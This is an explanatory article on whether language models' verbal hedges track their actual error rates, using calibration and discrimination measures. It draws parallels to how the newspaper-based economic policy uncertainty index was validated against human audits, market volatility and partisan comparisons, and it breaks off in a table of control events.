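# Do a language model's hedges track its errors? Validating uncertainty words against realized accuracy

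## What hedges are, and what it means for them to match errors

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a writer's commitment to a claim, such as "probably" or "I think". Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, hedge some of their answers. These hedges are useful to readers if hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones. Testing this requires collecting many answers, checking each against the facts, and comparing the error rates with and without hedges.

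*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a study of how models word their confidence and how people react, uses the capital of Mauritania as an example. A model might answer "It's Nouakchott", "It's probably Nouakchott" or "I'm not sure, but it may be Nouakchott". All three are correct, so no single answer can show that a hedge was well placed, just as one dry day can't refute a forecast of a 70% chance of rain. Hedges can only be judged over many answers. If a model's "probably" answers are right 70% of the time and its "I'm not sure" answers 40% of the time, a reader who knows this can decide which ones to look up. The absence of a hedge matters too, because readers seem to take it as a sign of confidence. When people in the study saw only the opening words of an answer, they chose to rely on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on phrases like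 "I'm certain".

### From fuzzy categories to doubtful claims

The linguistic term goes back to Lakoff's *Hedges* (1973), which used it for "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". Lakoff was interested in categories with blurred edges. "A penguin is sort of a bird" is true or close to true, while "a robin is sort of a bird" is false, because a robin simply is one. Someone who says this about penguins is not expressing doubt. Lakoff's list of hedges includes "sort of", "technically" and "very", but not "probably", "perhaps" or "I think".

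Later linguists defined hedges in terms of the speaker's attitude to a claim. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, trace this shift through Bruce Fraser, who described hedges as a way for speakers to signal how far they commit to the truth of a statement. This is the sense relevant to errors. Hedges are one kind of epistemic marker, a term for any phrase that signals how sure the writer is. "Maybe" is a hedge because it weakens a claim, while "I'm 100% certain" is an epistemic marker that strengthens one.

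Lakoff's older sense of "hedge" still causes problems for anyone who counts hedging words. A model that writes "roughly 4 million people" may be repeating a census figure from its prompt. "Roughly" makes the claim less precise, but the less precise claim may not be in any doubt.

Whether the prompt asked for a hedge also matters. Hedging is prompted when the instructions ask the model to state its certainty, and unprompted when the user just asks a question. Zhou and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023 and found epistemic markers in 5% of answers when the prompt didn't ask for one and 65% when it did. Those models are long out of date, and the percentages probably are too, but the gap is large enough that results from one setting cannot substitute for results from the other. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five models with publicly available weights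 in *Wrong with Confidence* and coded only unprompted hedges, reasoning that these are what an ordinary user sees.

### Hedges that express something other than doubt

People also hedge for reasons other than uncertainty, such as tact. In *Tactful or Doubtful?*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) asked 810 people in France to imagine their family doctor saying they would "possibly" develop either insomnia or deafness soon. The two conditions are about equally common there. For insomnia, 17.4% of participants thought the doctor chose "possibly" out of tact, compared with 60% for deafness. The rest thought the doctor was unsure. Participants who inferred tact also inferred a higher risk. For deafness, the probability they thought best fitted the word averaged 0.74, compared with 0.55 among those who inferred doubt.

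Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, studied speakers rather than listeners, and fixed the speakers' belief by giving them all the same probability. They told 132 American adults that a friend's second-hand car had a 50% chance of breaking down, or that the friend's shares had a 50% chance of losing value, and had them pick one of seven phrases to pass the news on. Tact or fear of blame accounted for 41.6% of the intentions that people reported afterwards. In the car scenario, 51.4% of the tactful speakers picked a phrase that meant less than even odds, compared with 13.8% of those who only wanted to inform.

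Models do something similar. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, gave people and three models of the time scenarios in which one character asks another how a performance went. Each scenario states the second character's true opinion on a scale from zero to three hearts, so there is nothing to be unsure about. As the opinion improved, human writers used less negative politeness, a term from politeness theory that covers hedging and indirectness. The models used more of it than people did, even in praise. Zhao and Hawkins suggest that training for harm reduction may be responsible, but they did not test this. They also scored hedges together with other kinds of indirectness.

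Cautious language can also come from concern about harm. An answer to "Why should you never mix bleach and ammonia?" can include long warnings without any doubt about the chemistry. Sadi and colleagues sensibly recorded safety caveats separately from hedges.

"Hedging" can also mean bringing an opposing point of view into an answer. Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2025) use the word this way in *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, and they state that they do not mean an expression of uncertainty. They asked seven models whether people of 205 national and ethnic identities should have rights such as owning property or seeking asylum. They expected no hedging, since the Universal Declaration of Human Rights grants these rights to everyone. In four of the seven models, the rate of hedging depended on which group the question named. Doubt about what the Declaration contains is unlikely to explain that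 pattern. *Clash of Languages* (2026), on political neutrality, uses a five-point hedging scale that combines opposing arguments, caveats and statements of uncertainty. Two papers that report a "hedging rate" may therefore have counted quite different things.

Finally, writers are sometimes vague on purpose. Keith, O'Connor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty over Uncertainty*, borrow a distinction from linguistics between a writer who lacks information and one who has it but leaves it out. Their writing can look identical. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) points out that earlier work on language models does not separate "performed hesitancy" from genuine hesitancy.

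So a raw count of hedges mixes those that express uncertainty with those that are merely polite or cautious, in proportions unknown in advance. If the polite and cautious hedges are spread evenly across right and wrong answers, they only weaken the measured link between hedging and errors. It is worse if they cluster on certain topics, such as medicine, because the count can then vary with topic and appear to track errors.

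### Three questions about the same word

Even if a hedge does express doubt, one still has to decide what to compare it with. Terranova and colleagues distinguish a model's internal confidence from the confidence its wording expresses and the confidence readers perceive. They estimate internal confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, or from how often it repeats an answer when sampled again. When the correctness of the answers is also considered, there are three separate questions: whether answers with hedges are wrong more often, whether hedges appear where the model's internal confidence is low, and whether readers take from a hedge the degree of doubt it is meant to convey.

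People confuse these questions, but a yes to one doesn't answer the others. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that is "confident" that the capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam, when it is actually Dodoma. If that model were sampled twenty times and answered Dar es Salaam every time, its confident wording would match its internal confidence perfectly, but the answer would still be wrong. Researchers call this match faithfulness, and it doesn't depend on whether the answer is true.

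Suppose a model writes "probably" before every capital city it names and gets 70 out of 100 right, but gives the same answer whenever someone repeats a question. If readers take "probably" to mean about 70%, the word matches the model's accuracy. The hedge still fails the comparison with internal confidence, because the model answers as consistently as if it were certain. And if readers take "probably" to mean 90%, the hedge misleads them, even though the model hasn't changed.

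### Calibration and discrimination

Hedges can match errors in two ways, through calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely expressed confidence agrees with the share of answers that are right at that confidence. For example, if a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it marks 70% are right. Discrimination is how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever scale it uses.

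The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort $N$ answers into groups by confidence. For each group $b$, containing $n_b$ answers, take the gap between the share that are right, $\text{acc}(b)$, and the average confidence, $\text{conf}(b)$. Then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

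Zero is perfect. For discrimination the usual measure is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simpler reading than the name suggests. Pick one wrong answer and one right answer at random, and let $u$ be how uncertain each one sounds:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(u_{\text{wrong}} > u_{\text{right}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(u_{\text{wrong}} = u_{\text{right}})$$

A value of 1 means every wrong answer sounds more uncertain than every right one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

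Here are ten invented answers, in the three wordings from the Mauritania example.

| Wording | Confidence assigned | Right | Wrong | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | 0.90 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| "Probably" | 0.70 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| "I'm not sure, but" | 0.40 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The values in the confidence column are assumptions, since readers differ over what number a word like "probably" stands for. With these values, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.07, or about 0.09. AUROC compares each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The wrong answer has lower confidence in 13 pairs, equal confidence in 7, and higher confidence in 4. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 16.5 / 24, or about 0.69.

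If all ten answers are instead marked 60%, regardless of wording, the labels are perfectly calibrated. Six of the ten answers are right, so the ECE is exactly zero. But every pair is tied, so AUROC drops to 0.5 and the labels don't help in deciding which answers to check.

The opposite failure is also possible. Suppose the six right answers are marked 90% and the four wrong ones 80%. AUROC is now 1, since the labels separate right from wrong perfectly, but the ECE is high, at 0.38, because answers marked 80% are never right. (ECE also depends on the grouping. With all ten answers in one group, it falls to 0.26, because the underconfidence on right answers cancels part of the overconfidence on wrong ones.) This failure is better than the first because anyone with an answer key can discover that "80%" means "wrong" in this model and relabel it, whereas relabelling ten identical labels can't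 separate right answers from wrong ones.

AUROC suits hedges for another reason, which is that it needs only an order, from more certain wording to less, and no numbers. When an answer either has a hedge or doesn't, it reduces to a very short formula:

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(h_{\text{wrong}} - h_{\text{right}})$$

where $h_{\text{wrong}}$ is the share of wrong answers that carry a hedge and $h_{\text{right}}$ the share of right ones. Sadi and colleagues argue that a useful hedge should appear more often on errors, and in their data it did: 24.7% of wrong answers had one and 11.1% of right answers. That sounds like a strong signal, more than two to one. Put the figures in the formula and the result is 0.57, close to the 0.56 they report for a slightly finer code with three levels of certainty. Most answers of both kinds carry no hedge, so most pairs are ties.

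### Does the count measure what it should?

A good AUROC on one set of questions wouldn't show what the hedge count actually measures. People who design measurements call this a question of validity, and three kinds of validity matter here. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) note in *Measurement and Fairness* that disciplines draw the boundaries between them differently.

Content validity here means that the count includes the right words. A search for "uncertain" and "uncertainty" will miss phrases such as "it remains unclear", an example from Keith and colleagues that plainly expresses uncertainty. A list that counts every "might" has the opposite problem, because it includes uses that are tactful rather than uncertain.

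Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of related things. Hedges can be compared with the confidence percentage a model gives when asked, and with the consistency of its answers over repeated samples. Agreement supports the hedges' validity, but less strongly than it appears to, because all three measures come from the same model and may share its mistakes.

Users of a model's answers care most about criterion validity. A measure has criterion validity if it correlates with an outcome outside itself, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, calls an external criterion. For hedges, that criterion is the realized error rate, the share of answers found to be wrong when checked.

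Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis built their economic policy uncertainty index from the share of newspaper articles that contain certain words, including "uncertain" and "uncertainty". They faced the same objection that applies to a count of hedges, that people use these words for many reasons and the total may not mean anything. They and their critics tested the index by having people read the articles and by comparing it with other series, such as stock market volatility. This makes the index a useful precedent for studying hedges. Keith and colleagues treat the true level of policy uncertainty as unobservable, so economists can only test their index against stand-ins, whereas researchers can check a language model's answers to factual questions against the correct answers. No published study appears to have put a model's hedges through the economists' full set of tests, although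 the hardest one, comparison with the truth, is easier to run on a chatbot than on a newspaper.

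## How the newspaper uncertainty index is built and checked by human readers

The economic policy uncertainty index, or EPU index, starts from a simple count of newspaper articles. Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, searched the archives of ten large American newspapers, month by month from January 1985, for articles with at least one term from each of three groups:

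- economy: "economic" or "economy"
- uncertainty: "uncertain" or "uncertainty"
- policy: "Congress", "deficit", "Federal Reserve", "legislation", "regulation" or "White House"

Variants such as "regulatory" and "the Fed" also count. The terms can appear anywhere in the article and need not be related. If a reporter calls the harvest uncertain in the first paragraph and mentions the economy and Congress in the tenth, the article matches, even if nobody in it is unsure about policy.

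### From matches to an index

Raw counts of matches would mostly show which papers are big and when they printed more. So for each newspaper $i$ and month $t$, Baker and colleagues divide the number of matches by the number of all articles in that paper and month, which gives a share $X_{it}$. They then divide each paper's shares by their standard deviation $\sigma_i$ over 1985 to 2009, so that every paper's series varies by the same amount. Finally they average across the ten papers and rescale the result so that its mean over 1985 to 2009, $M$ before rescaling, becomes 100:

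$$\text{EPU}_t = \frac{100}{M} \cdot \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{X_{it}}{\sigma_i}$$

In the same calculation for two invented papers over three months, the standard deviation of the shares is 0.1 percentage points for paper A and 0.5 for paper B.

| Month | A: matches / all | A: share | A: share ÷ 0.1 | B: matches / all | B: share | B: share ÷ 0.5 | Average | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
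| January | 10 / 10,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 10 / 2,000 | 0.5% | 1 | 1.0 | 50 |
| February | 20 / 10,000 | 0.2% | 2 | 30 / 2,000 | 1.5% | 3 | 2.5 | 125 |
| March | 36 / 12,000 | 0.3% | 3 | 20 / 2,000 | 1.0% | 2 | 2.5 | 125 |

The averages have a mean of 2, so the last step multiplies them by 50. Paper A's matches rise by 80% from February to March, but its share rises by only 50%, because the paper also printed more articles. Averaging the shares without first dividing them by their standard deviations would have given an index of 50, 142 and 108, and the fall in March would have come entirely from paper B, whose share swings five times as widely as paper A's.

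The scale has no natural unit, so a value of 125 means 25% above the index's own average. It doesn't measure how many articles matched or how unsure anyone was. The index is still in use. FRED's version, *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for United States (USEPUINDXM)*, combines three types of component and stood at 212 in April 2026.

### Two years of reading

Baker and colleagues ran a human audit to check whether matching articles discuss uncertainty about policy. Trained readers coded a random sample of articles, and the researchers compared their codes with the computer's. The audit took six months to design and another 18 to run.

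They began by reading a few hundred articles, then coded 2,000 more in a pilot with student assistants. They used the pilot to find where readers got stuck and to write a 65-page guide. Under the guide, readers count remarks about uncertain tax revenues if the uncertainty comes at least partly from policy choices, but not if it comes entirely from the state of the economy, a distinction that a word search can't make.

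For the full audit, the researchers recruited new teams. Each reader coded at least 100 practice articles, reviewed them in a one-on-one meeting, and attended weekly sessions on hard cases. The teams read 12,009 articles from 1900 to 2012, sampled at random within each newspaper and month. About a quarter went to more than one reader, partly to keep everyone careful. The teams read the articles in random order so that changes in how they coded as they gained practice would not look like changes in the news over time.

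### Choosing the policy words

The audit also supplied the policy terms. When readers decided that an article discussed policy uncertainty, they noted the policy words in the relevant passages. Fifteen terms came up often in articles from 1985 to 2012, including "tax", "budget", "spending", "war" and "government", but those five did not make the final list.

Baker and colleagues tried all 32,192 sets of four or more of the fifteen terms (the $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ possible sets minus the 576 with fewer than four). For each set, a computer coded every article in the sample, and the researchers counted false positives, which are articles that the computer flagged but the readers didn't, and false negatives, which are articles that the readers flagged but the computer didn't. They kept the set with the lowest sum of the two error rates, which is the list of six terms above.

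The index's search terms do not include "tax". Adding it would have caught more of the right articles but increased false positives even more. One false positive would have been a 1991 report on Treasury prices that mentions economic uncertainty and "tax-exempt securities" but not policy. More elaborate rules, such as requiring "government" and "tax" together, did not perform materially better, which surprised the researchers.

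Picking the best of 32,000 candidate sets of terms on one sample slightly overstates the winner's accuracy, since some of its advantage is luck. Baker and colleagues reply, in effect, that they chose the terms for accuracy on single articles and did not use movements over time. Checking whether the index rises and falls in the right months is therefore a partly independent test.

### Comparing the two series

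For that test they built two versions of the index from the audit articles. The human version uses the share of articles in each quarter that readers flagged, and the computer version uses the share that matched the keywords. The correlation between the two is 0.86 in quarterly data from 1985 to 2012 and 0.93 in yearly data from 1900 to 2010.

These figures are high, but part of the agreement comes from how both series were calculated. All the audited articles came from a pool of articles containing economy and uncertainty words, so the share flagged within the pool doesn't measure the pool's size. To account for its size, Baker and colleagues multiplied both series by the rate at which the ten newspapers printed such articles. Suppose this rate doubles in a crisis, while the share that readers flag rises from 40% to 50% and the share that the keywords flag falls from 50% to 40%. Both series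 still rise after the multiplication, even though the shares moved in opposite directions. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison incorporates the computer's selection of articles for the pool.

Hartley (2025), in *Narratives to Numbers*, rebuilt both series from the audit articles alone, without the shared multiplier. The quarterly correlation between the keyword and reader series was then only 0.33, and 0.24 from 2006 on. These figures may understate how well the keywords work, because Hartley averages over newspapers with few audit articles per quarter, so single misclassifications weigh heavily. But the same problem affected the language models that Hartley trained on the readers' codes, and their series correlated with the human one at 0.71 to 0.82. The 0.86 correlation fairly describes the index as a whole, but much of it probably comes from the economy and uncertainty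 words, which the audit didn't test.

### Why the pattern of errors matters more than their number

Baker and colleagues ran another check that gets less attention than the 0.86 correlation but is arguably more important. They subtracted the human series from the computer series for each quarter. The difference had a correlation of -0.02 with GDP growth and 0.004 with the human series.

A keyword rule that wrongly flags the same large share of articles every quarter makes many mistakes. These flatten the swings in the index, but a constant error can't create a correlation with anything. Another rule might be nearly always right but flag a few irrelevant articles in every recession. Its error rate is tiny, yet it makes the index rise whenever the economy shrinks. An economist who uses that index will find that policy uncertainty rises in recessions, even if the human readers saw no such pattern.

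In symbols, let $H_t$ be the human series, $C_t$ the computer series and $e_t = C_t - H_t$ the error. For any outcome $y_t$, such as growth,

$$\text{cov}(C,y) = \text{cov}(H,y) + \text{cov}(e,y)$$

The last term is the false link, and the correlation of -0.02 suggests that for GDP growth it is close to zero. If the error is also unrelated to $H$, as the 0.004 indicates, the only remaining harm is that noise dilutes real relationships. An estimated effect of the index on $y$ then shrinks by the factor

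$$\frac{\text{var}(H)}{\text{var}(C)} = \text{corr}(C,H)^2 = 0.86^2 \approx 0.74$$

So the economist would underestimate the effect by about a quarter and still get its sign right.

The same reasoning applies to any automatic count of hedges. Researchers can adapt the economists' check by having people code hedges in a sample of answers, then testing whether the program's counting errors depend on whether the answer was right.

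The check has limits. The period from 1985 to 2012 contains only 112 quarters, so a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation of nearly 0.2 in either direction. Both series also use the same multiplier, so any error in it cancels out of the difference between them.

An index that passes the test for one outcome may fail it for another. Hartley revisited an earlier finding that stock returns fall in months when policy uncertainty rises. The published index for 1900 to 1950 reproduced the relationship, with a coefficient of -0.033. An index from a language model trained on the audit gave -0.004, indistinguishable from zero. When Hartley kept only articles with a negative tone, the relationship returned, with a coefficient of -0.029 on the loosest setting. One plausible explanation is that reporters use the word "uncertainty" when they are alarmed, so the keywords measure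 alarm as well as uncertainty. Hartley's index also comes from a different newspaper archive, but that wouldn't explain why selecting by tone restores the result.

### What the audit could not find

Baker and colleagues sampled only articles that already met the economy and uncertainty criteria. Just 0.5% of all articles in their newspapers do, so with a sample of all articles, the students would have spent months reading irrelevant ones. But the audit can't find articles that express uncertainty in other words. If a reporter wrote that nobody knew what Congress would do about taxes, and never used "uncertain" or "uncertainty", no auditor saw the article.

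The index shows no large spike for the government shutdowns of November 1995 to January 1996. Baker and colleagues found more than 8,000 articles about the shutdowns in a wider archive, and fewer than 2% of them mentioned uncertainty. They conclude that political turmoil doesn't necessarily raise policy uncertainty. That may well be right, but the index would also show no large spike if reporters had expressed their uncertainty in different words, and we can't tell from the audit which happened.

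The gap also affects estimates of the share of relevant articles that the keywords find. Suppose the keywords find 70% of the relevant articles in the audit pool, but half of all relevant articles never entered the pool because they use other words. The true share is then 35%. Nobody knows the real numbers, because measuring them would require reading articles outside the pool.

### How far the readers agreed

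Keith and colleagues checked the released audit files and found that only 16% of the documents had codes from more than one person. These documents account for 27% of all the codes, so the "quarter" in the original paper may refer to codes rather than articles. Two people who read the same article agreed 80% of the time.

Some of that agreement is luck. Readers said yes to about 43% of these articles, and two people who said yes at random at that rate would disagree $2 \times 0.43 \times 0.57 = 49\%$ of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, compares the disagreement observed with the disagreement expected from chance:

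$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{0.20}{0.49} \approx 0.6$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Keith and colleagues call 0.60 moderate, which seems fair given that the readers had a 65-page guide and weekly meetings.

Keith and colleagues had ten analysts and PhD students recode 37 of the articles to help tell whether the original readers disagreed because they were careless or because the articles are ambiguous. The new codes matched the original ones in 70% of comparisons for articles on which the original readers had been unanimous, and in 50% for articles on which they had disagreed. This suggests that some articles are inherently harder to classify. The evidence is weak, though, because the sample is tiny, the new instructions were much shorter, and the new readers agreed among themselves about equally often on both groups of articles.

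The individual cases are more persuasive. In one op-ed, a Florida business owner argues that the government should allow two phone companies to merge. The owner never says the outcome is in doubt, but there would be little point in arguing for the merger otherwise. Two of the five new readers counted this as policy uncertainty and three did not. It's hard to say that either group made a mistake.

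### Keywords against a trained classifier

Keith and colleagues also tested the keywords on 687 audit articles from 2007 to 2012. Precision, the share of keyword-flagged articles that readers had also flagged, was 0.61. Recall, the share of reader-flagged articles that the keywords found, was 0.69. Together with the overall accuracy of 0.70, these figures imply that the keywords also flagged about 29% of the articles that readers had rejected. For a yes-or-no signal, that gives an AUROC of about 0.70. The hedges that Sadi and colleagues counted reached 0.57, but that score measures how well hedges predict whether an answer is wrong, which is harder than matching a person's reading of the same text.

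A simple statistical classifier trained on 1,844 earlier audit articles did slightly better than the keywords, with a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.72. Keith and colleagues then applied both methods to the *New York Times* from 1990 to 2006 and built an index from each. The two indices correlated at only 0.38, even though the methods were similarly accurate on single articles. Keith and colleagues call this "a concerning implication for the validity of the index".

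It is concerning, but it doesn't show that the keywords are at fault. The classifier was trained only on articles that contained economy and uncertainty words, but was then applied to articles such as sports reports and obituaries. It put the share of articles about policy uncertainty at roughly 20% or 40%, depending on how its output was added up. Both figures are too high for a newspaper, and Keith and colleagues suspect a bias towards the proportions in the training data. They prefer the classifier partly because they report that its index follows expected stock market volatility more closely, with a correlation of 0.26. But they give two correlations for the keyword index, 0.15 in the text and 0.37 in a table, and only the first is lower than the classifier's.

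Their other objection is about what the index measures. They distinguish real uncertainty about policy from the uncertainty that journalists express and the uncertainty that people perceive. Baker and colleagues use expressed uncertainty as a stand-in for real uncertainty, but what gets into print also depends on whether reporters can reach their sources and what editors choose to run. In the audit, only 5% of the articles that readers flagged were mainly about uncertainty going down, apparently because editors don't consider that news.

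Keith and colleagues add that perceived uncertainty may be what matters for the economy, because a company that believes policy is unpredictable may put off hiring even if it is wrong. In that case, disagreement between readers in the audit partly reflects real differences in what people take from the same article, as well as noise. The three kinds of uncertainty closely parallel a model's internal confidence, the confidence its wording expresses, and the confidence readers perceive.

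### Replacing the keywords with language models

Economists have since begun using language models to read the articles. In *The AI-GPR Index*, Iacoviello and Tong (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to score about 5 million articles from three newspapers between 1960 and 2025 for a related index of geopolitical risk. They report fewer false positives than with keywords.

Hartley trained several models on the audit readers' codes for policy uncertainty and tested them on articles held back from training. The best model found 82% of the articles that readers had flagged, while the keywords found 45%. The 45% is well below the 69% in the test by Keith and colleagues, probably in part because Hartley's figure covers articles back to 1900, when reporters wrote differently. One of the models made more mistakes where the readers had been unsure, with an error rate of 37% on articles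 they had marked as uncertain and 18% on those they had marked as certain. The keyword rule's error rate was about 40% on both.

Hartley's best models have an overall accuracy of 76% to 82%, depending on the model and the test articles. Two human readers agree 80% of the time. By this measure, the models have little room to improve, because a model that disagrees with one reader may agree with another.

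A trained model gives each article a probability instead of just checking whether a keyword is present, so researchers have to choose a cut-off. Hartley raised the cut-off from 0.40 to 0.90 for articles with a negative tone. In the articles that remained, military terms were 59% less frequent and terms for foreign nations were 70% less frequent. The stricter cut-off changed the subject of the index to mostly domestic economic news, and the link with stock returns disappeared.

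*Beyond Keywords* (Trust, 2026) tried to replace the readers' codes with machine-made labels. Trust gave five openly available models a prompt that paraphrases the audit guide and compared their labels with the human ones using Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance. The best single model reached 0.35, and a statistical method that weights the models by their estimated reliability reached 0.48. Some of the numbers look odd. A simple majority vote scored about zero, although four of the five models did clearly better, and two models of different sizes have identical scores. Even so, the overall result is believable: models trained on human codes were the most accurate, at 76%, compared with 73% for the best model trained on machine-made labels.

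## How the newspaper index is checked against markets, other texts and outcomes

The human audit compares the keyword results with the judgments of people who read the same articles, so it can't show whether newspapers are a good guide to uncertainty. Reporters might write more about uncertainty because their paper dislikes the government, or because the word is in fashion, even when businesses and investors are no more uncertain than usual. To test for this, Baker and colleagues compared their index with evidence from outside the articles, though some of that evidence is less independent of newspapers than it first appears.

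### Expected stock market volatility

The VIX measures how much volatility investors expect in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over the next 30 days. It is calculated from the prices of options, which can protect investors against swings in share prices and cost more when investors expect large swings. The VIX is a good check on a word count because it can rise even if nobody writes the word "uncertain". Wars and financial crises should make both reporters and investors more uncertain, so a newspaper index that moved independently of the VIX would be suspect.

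The correlation between the two is 0.58, so either series accounts for about a third of the variance in the other ($0.58^2 \approx 0.34$). The rest may be unexplained because counting words is a crude method, or because the two series measure uncertainty about different things. To find out, Baker and colleagues kept the economy and uncertainty words but replaced the policy words with "stock price", "equity price" and "stock market". The correlation with the VIX rose to 0.73, even though they used their first list of words without tuning it.

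Changing the topic words improved the match, so crude counting can't explain the whole gap. The method can track investors' expectations reasonably well when the words match the topic, and part of the original gap comes from the difference between policy and shares. The individual disagreements fit this explanation. The VIX rose more during the Asian financial crisis, the WorldCom accounting fraud and the collapse of Lehman Brothers, while the newspaper index rose more around the Gulf wars, the election of new presidents, and fights over taxes and spending. But topic doesn't explain everything, since nearly half of the variance is unshared even at a correlation of 0.73. The VIX also covers only the next 30 days and only listed companies, which account for about a third of private employment.

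The survey *Economic Policy Uncertainty* (Kaveh-Yazdy and Zarifzadeh, 2023) describes another index, by Manela and Moreira, that uses a regression to find the words in front-page *Wall Street Journal* articles that best predict the VIX. A close match between this index and the VIX is partly a result of the fitting, so it is not independent evidence that the words measure uncertainty.

### When the two series part

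The link between the newspaper index and the VIX is also unstable. From late 2016 to the end of 2017, policy uncertainty was high and the VIX was extremely low. *High policy uncertainty and low implied market volatility* (Białkowski, Dang and Wei, 2022) found that the link weakens when political signals are low quality, when investors disagree more, and when share prices are doing exceptionally well.

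The newspaper indices and expected volatility diverged again in the autumn of 2024. The indices surged in the United States and the euro area while expected volatility stayed fairly low until March 2025, according to *Financial market volatility and economic policy uncertainty* (Martorana and Mistak, 2025), an article in the European Central Bank's bulletin. On 2 April the American government announced new tariffs, share prices fell sharply, and volatility jumped to match the indices. Using German data from 2000 to April 2025, Martorana and Mistak found that policy uncertainty and expected volatility are more likely to diverge when shares have risen in most of the previous six months.

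This episode could count as a success for the newspapers, which reported the uncertainty months before investors reacted to it. But investors may have been right to ignore the talk until a large tariff arrived. Or they may have been just as unsure all along and only started to demand more compensation for it when the market turned, which is close to what Martorana and Mistak suggest. The data don't settle the matter, because neither series gives the true level of uncertainty. The asset manager State Street noted that the VIX closed at just 17.44 on 20 May 2026 despite high policy uncertainty, so the puzzle remains.

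### Other texts and large stock moves

The US Federal Reserve publishes the Beige Book, a summary of what businesses and other contacts have told its 12 regional banks, eight times a year. Baker and colleagues counted words beginning with "uncertain" in each issue and read every passage to see whether it concerned policy. The resulting measure of policy uncertainty correlated with the newspaper index at 0.54 in quarterly data, which suggests that, on the whole, policy uncertainty concerned businesses as well as journalists. Unlike the newspaper index, though, the Beige Book measure barely rose at the start of the financial crisis and only began to climb in the second half of 2009.

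Like the newspaper index, the Beige Book count misses doubts expressed in other words. A comparison with large stock moves avoids that problem. Baker and colleagues found every day from 1900 to 2012 on which the American stock index rose or fell by more than 2.5%, then read the next day's *New York Times* and *Wall Street Journal* to see whether the papers attributed the move to policy news. The yearly number of such days correlated with the yearly newspaper index at 0.78.

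That correlation is high, but the two series are not fully independent. The size of a stock move is market data, but the explanation for it comes from journalists at those two papers, which are among the six behind the long-run index. Reporters who attribute too much to politics would push up both series. Both are also especially high in the 1930s and around the Great Recession, and two such periods can contribute a lot to a correlation over 113 years.

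### Whether newspapers of the left and right agree

If right-leaning papers exaggerate uncertainty under Democratic presidents, and left-leaning papers do so under Republicans, the index partly measures who is in power. To test for this, Baker and colleagues used an existing ranking of newspapers by political slant, based on how often they use each party's favoured phrases, such as "death tax" (Republican) or "estate tax" (Democratic). They built separate indices from the five most Republican and the five most Democratic of their ten papers. The two indices correlated at 0.92.

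Landowska, Kłopotek and Zhang (2026), in *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland*, ran a similar test on a new Polish index, which covers January 2000 to June 2026 and uses six newspapers. They compared the liberal *Gazeta Wyborcza* with the conservative *Gazeta Polska Codziennie* and found a correlation of 0.66. This doesn't necessarily mean that Polish papers are more partisan. The American figure compares averages of five papers, and averaging removes much of the noise in each one. If any two papers correlate at 0.66, the averages of two groups of five will correlate at

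$$\frac{5 \times 0.66}{1 + 4 \times 0.66} \approx 0.91$$

which is almost exactly the American result.

When Landowska and colleagues compared month-to-month changes, the correlation between the two papers fell to 0.07. They attribute this to noise, since a single paper's share of matching articles varies a lot from month to month. Their other pairs of papers support this explanation. Even the highest correlation, between the business dailies *Parkiet* and *Puls Biznesu*, was only 0.34. But that much noise could also hide a real political difference.

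So they tested for slant directly, by measuring how much each of the two papers departed from the average of the others under different governments. The liberal paper wrote relatively less about uncertainty while the conservative Law and Justice party was in power, the opposite of what slant would predict. The conservative paper also wrote relatively less in those years, as slant would predict, but the evidence for that was weak. With both papers pooled, whether a paper's own side was in opposition made almost no difference to how much it wrote about uncertainty.

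These comparisons can only detect biases that differ between papers. If editors at all the papers came to favor the word "uncertainty" after 2008, the left-leaning and right-leaning indices would rise together and could still correlate at 0.92.

Baker and colleagues also cite "a market use validation", arguing that Bloomberg, Haver, Reuters and FRED all carry the index because banks, companies and policymakers want it. This is the weakest of their checks. A lack of demand would have been a bad sign, but people can have good reasons to follow a number that measures the wrong thing. A trader, for example, may follow the index only because other traders do. FRED is also free, so use of the index there doesn't show that anyone would pay for it.

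### Whether the index measures something else

High correlations with measures of uncertainty are weaker evidence for the index if it correlates just as strongly with measures of something else. Baker and colleagues report, in a footnote, a correlation of -0.74 between their index and the Michigan Consumer Sentiment Index, which surveys American households' views of their finances and the economy. That is stronger than the index's correlation with the VIX. This doesn't invalidate the index, because pessimism and uncertainty often occur together, and they call the relationship between confidence and uncertainty "murky". But it is consistent with Hartley's finding that the historical link with stock returns reappeared only after selecting articles with a negative tone.

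Landowska and colleagues also checked whether their index rises with any big news. They picked three heavily covered events that they considered unrelated to economic policy uncertainty and measured how many standard deviations the index stood from its recent baseline, counting +1 or more as a reaction.

| Event | Type, according to Landowska and colleagues | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Poland joins the EU, May 2004 | control | +0.1 |
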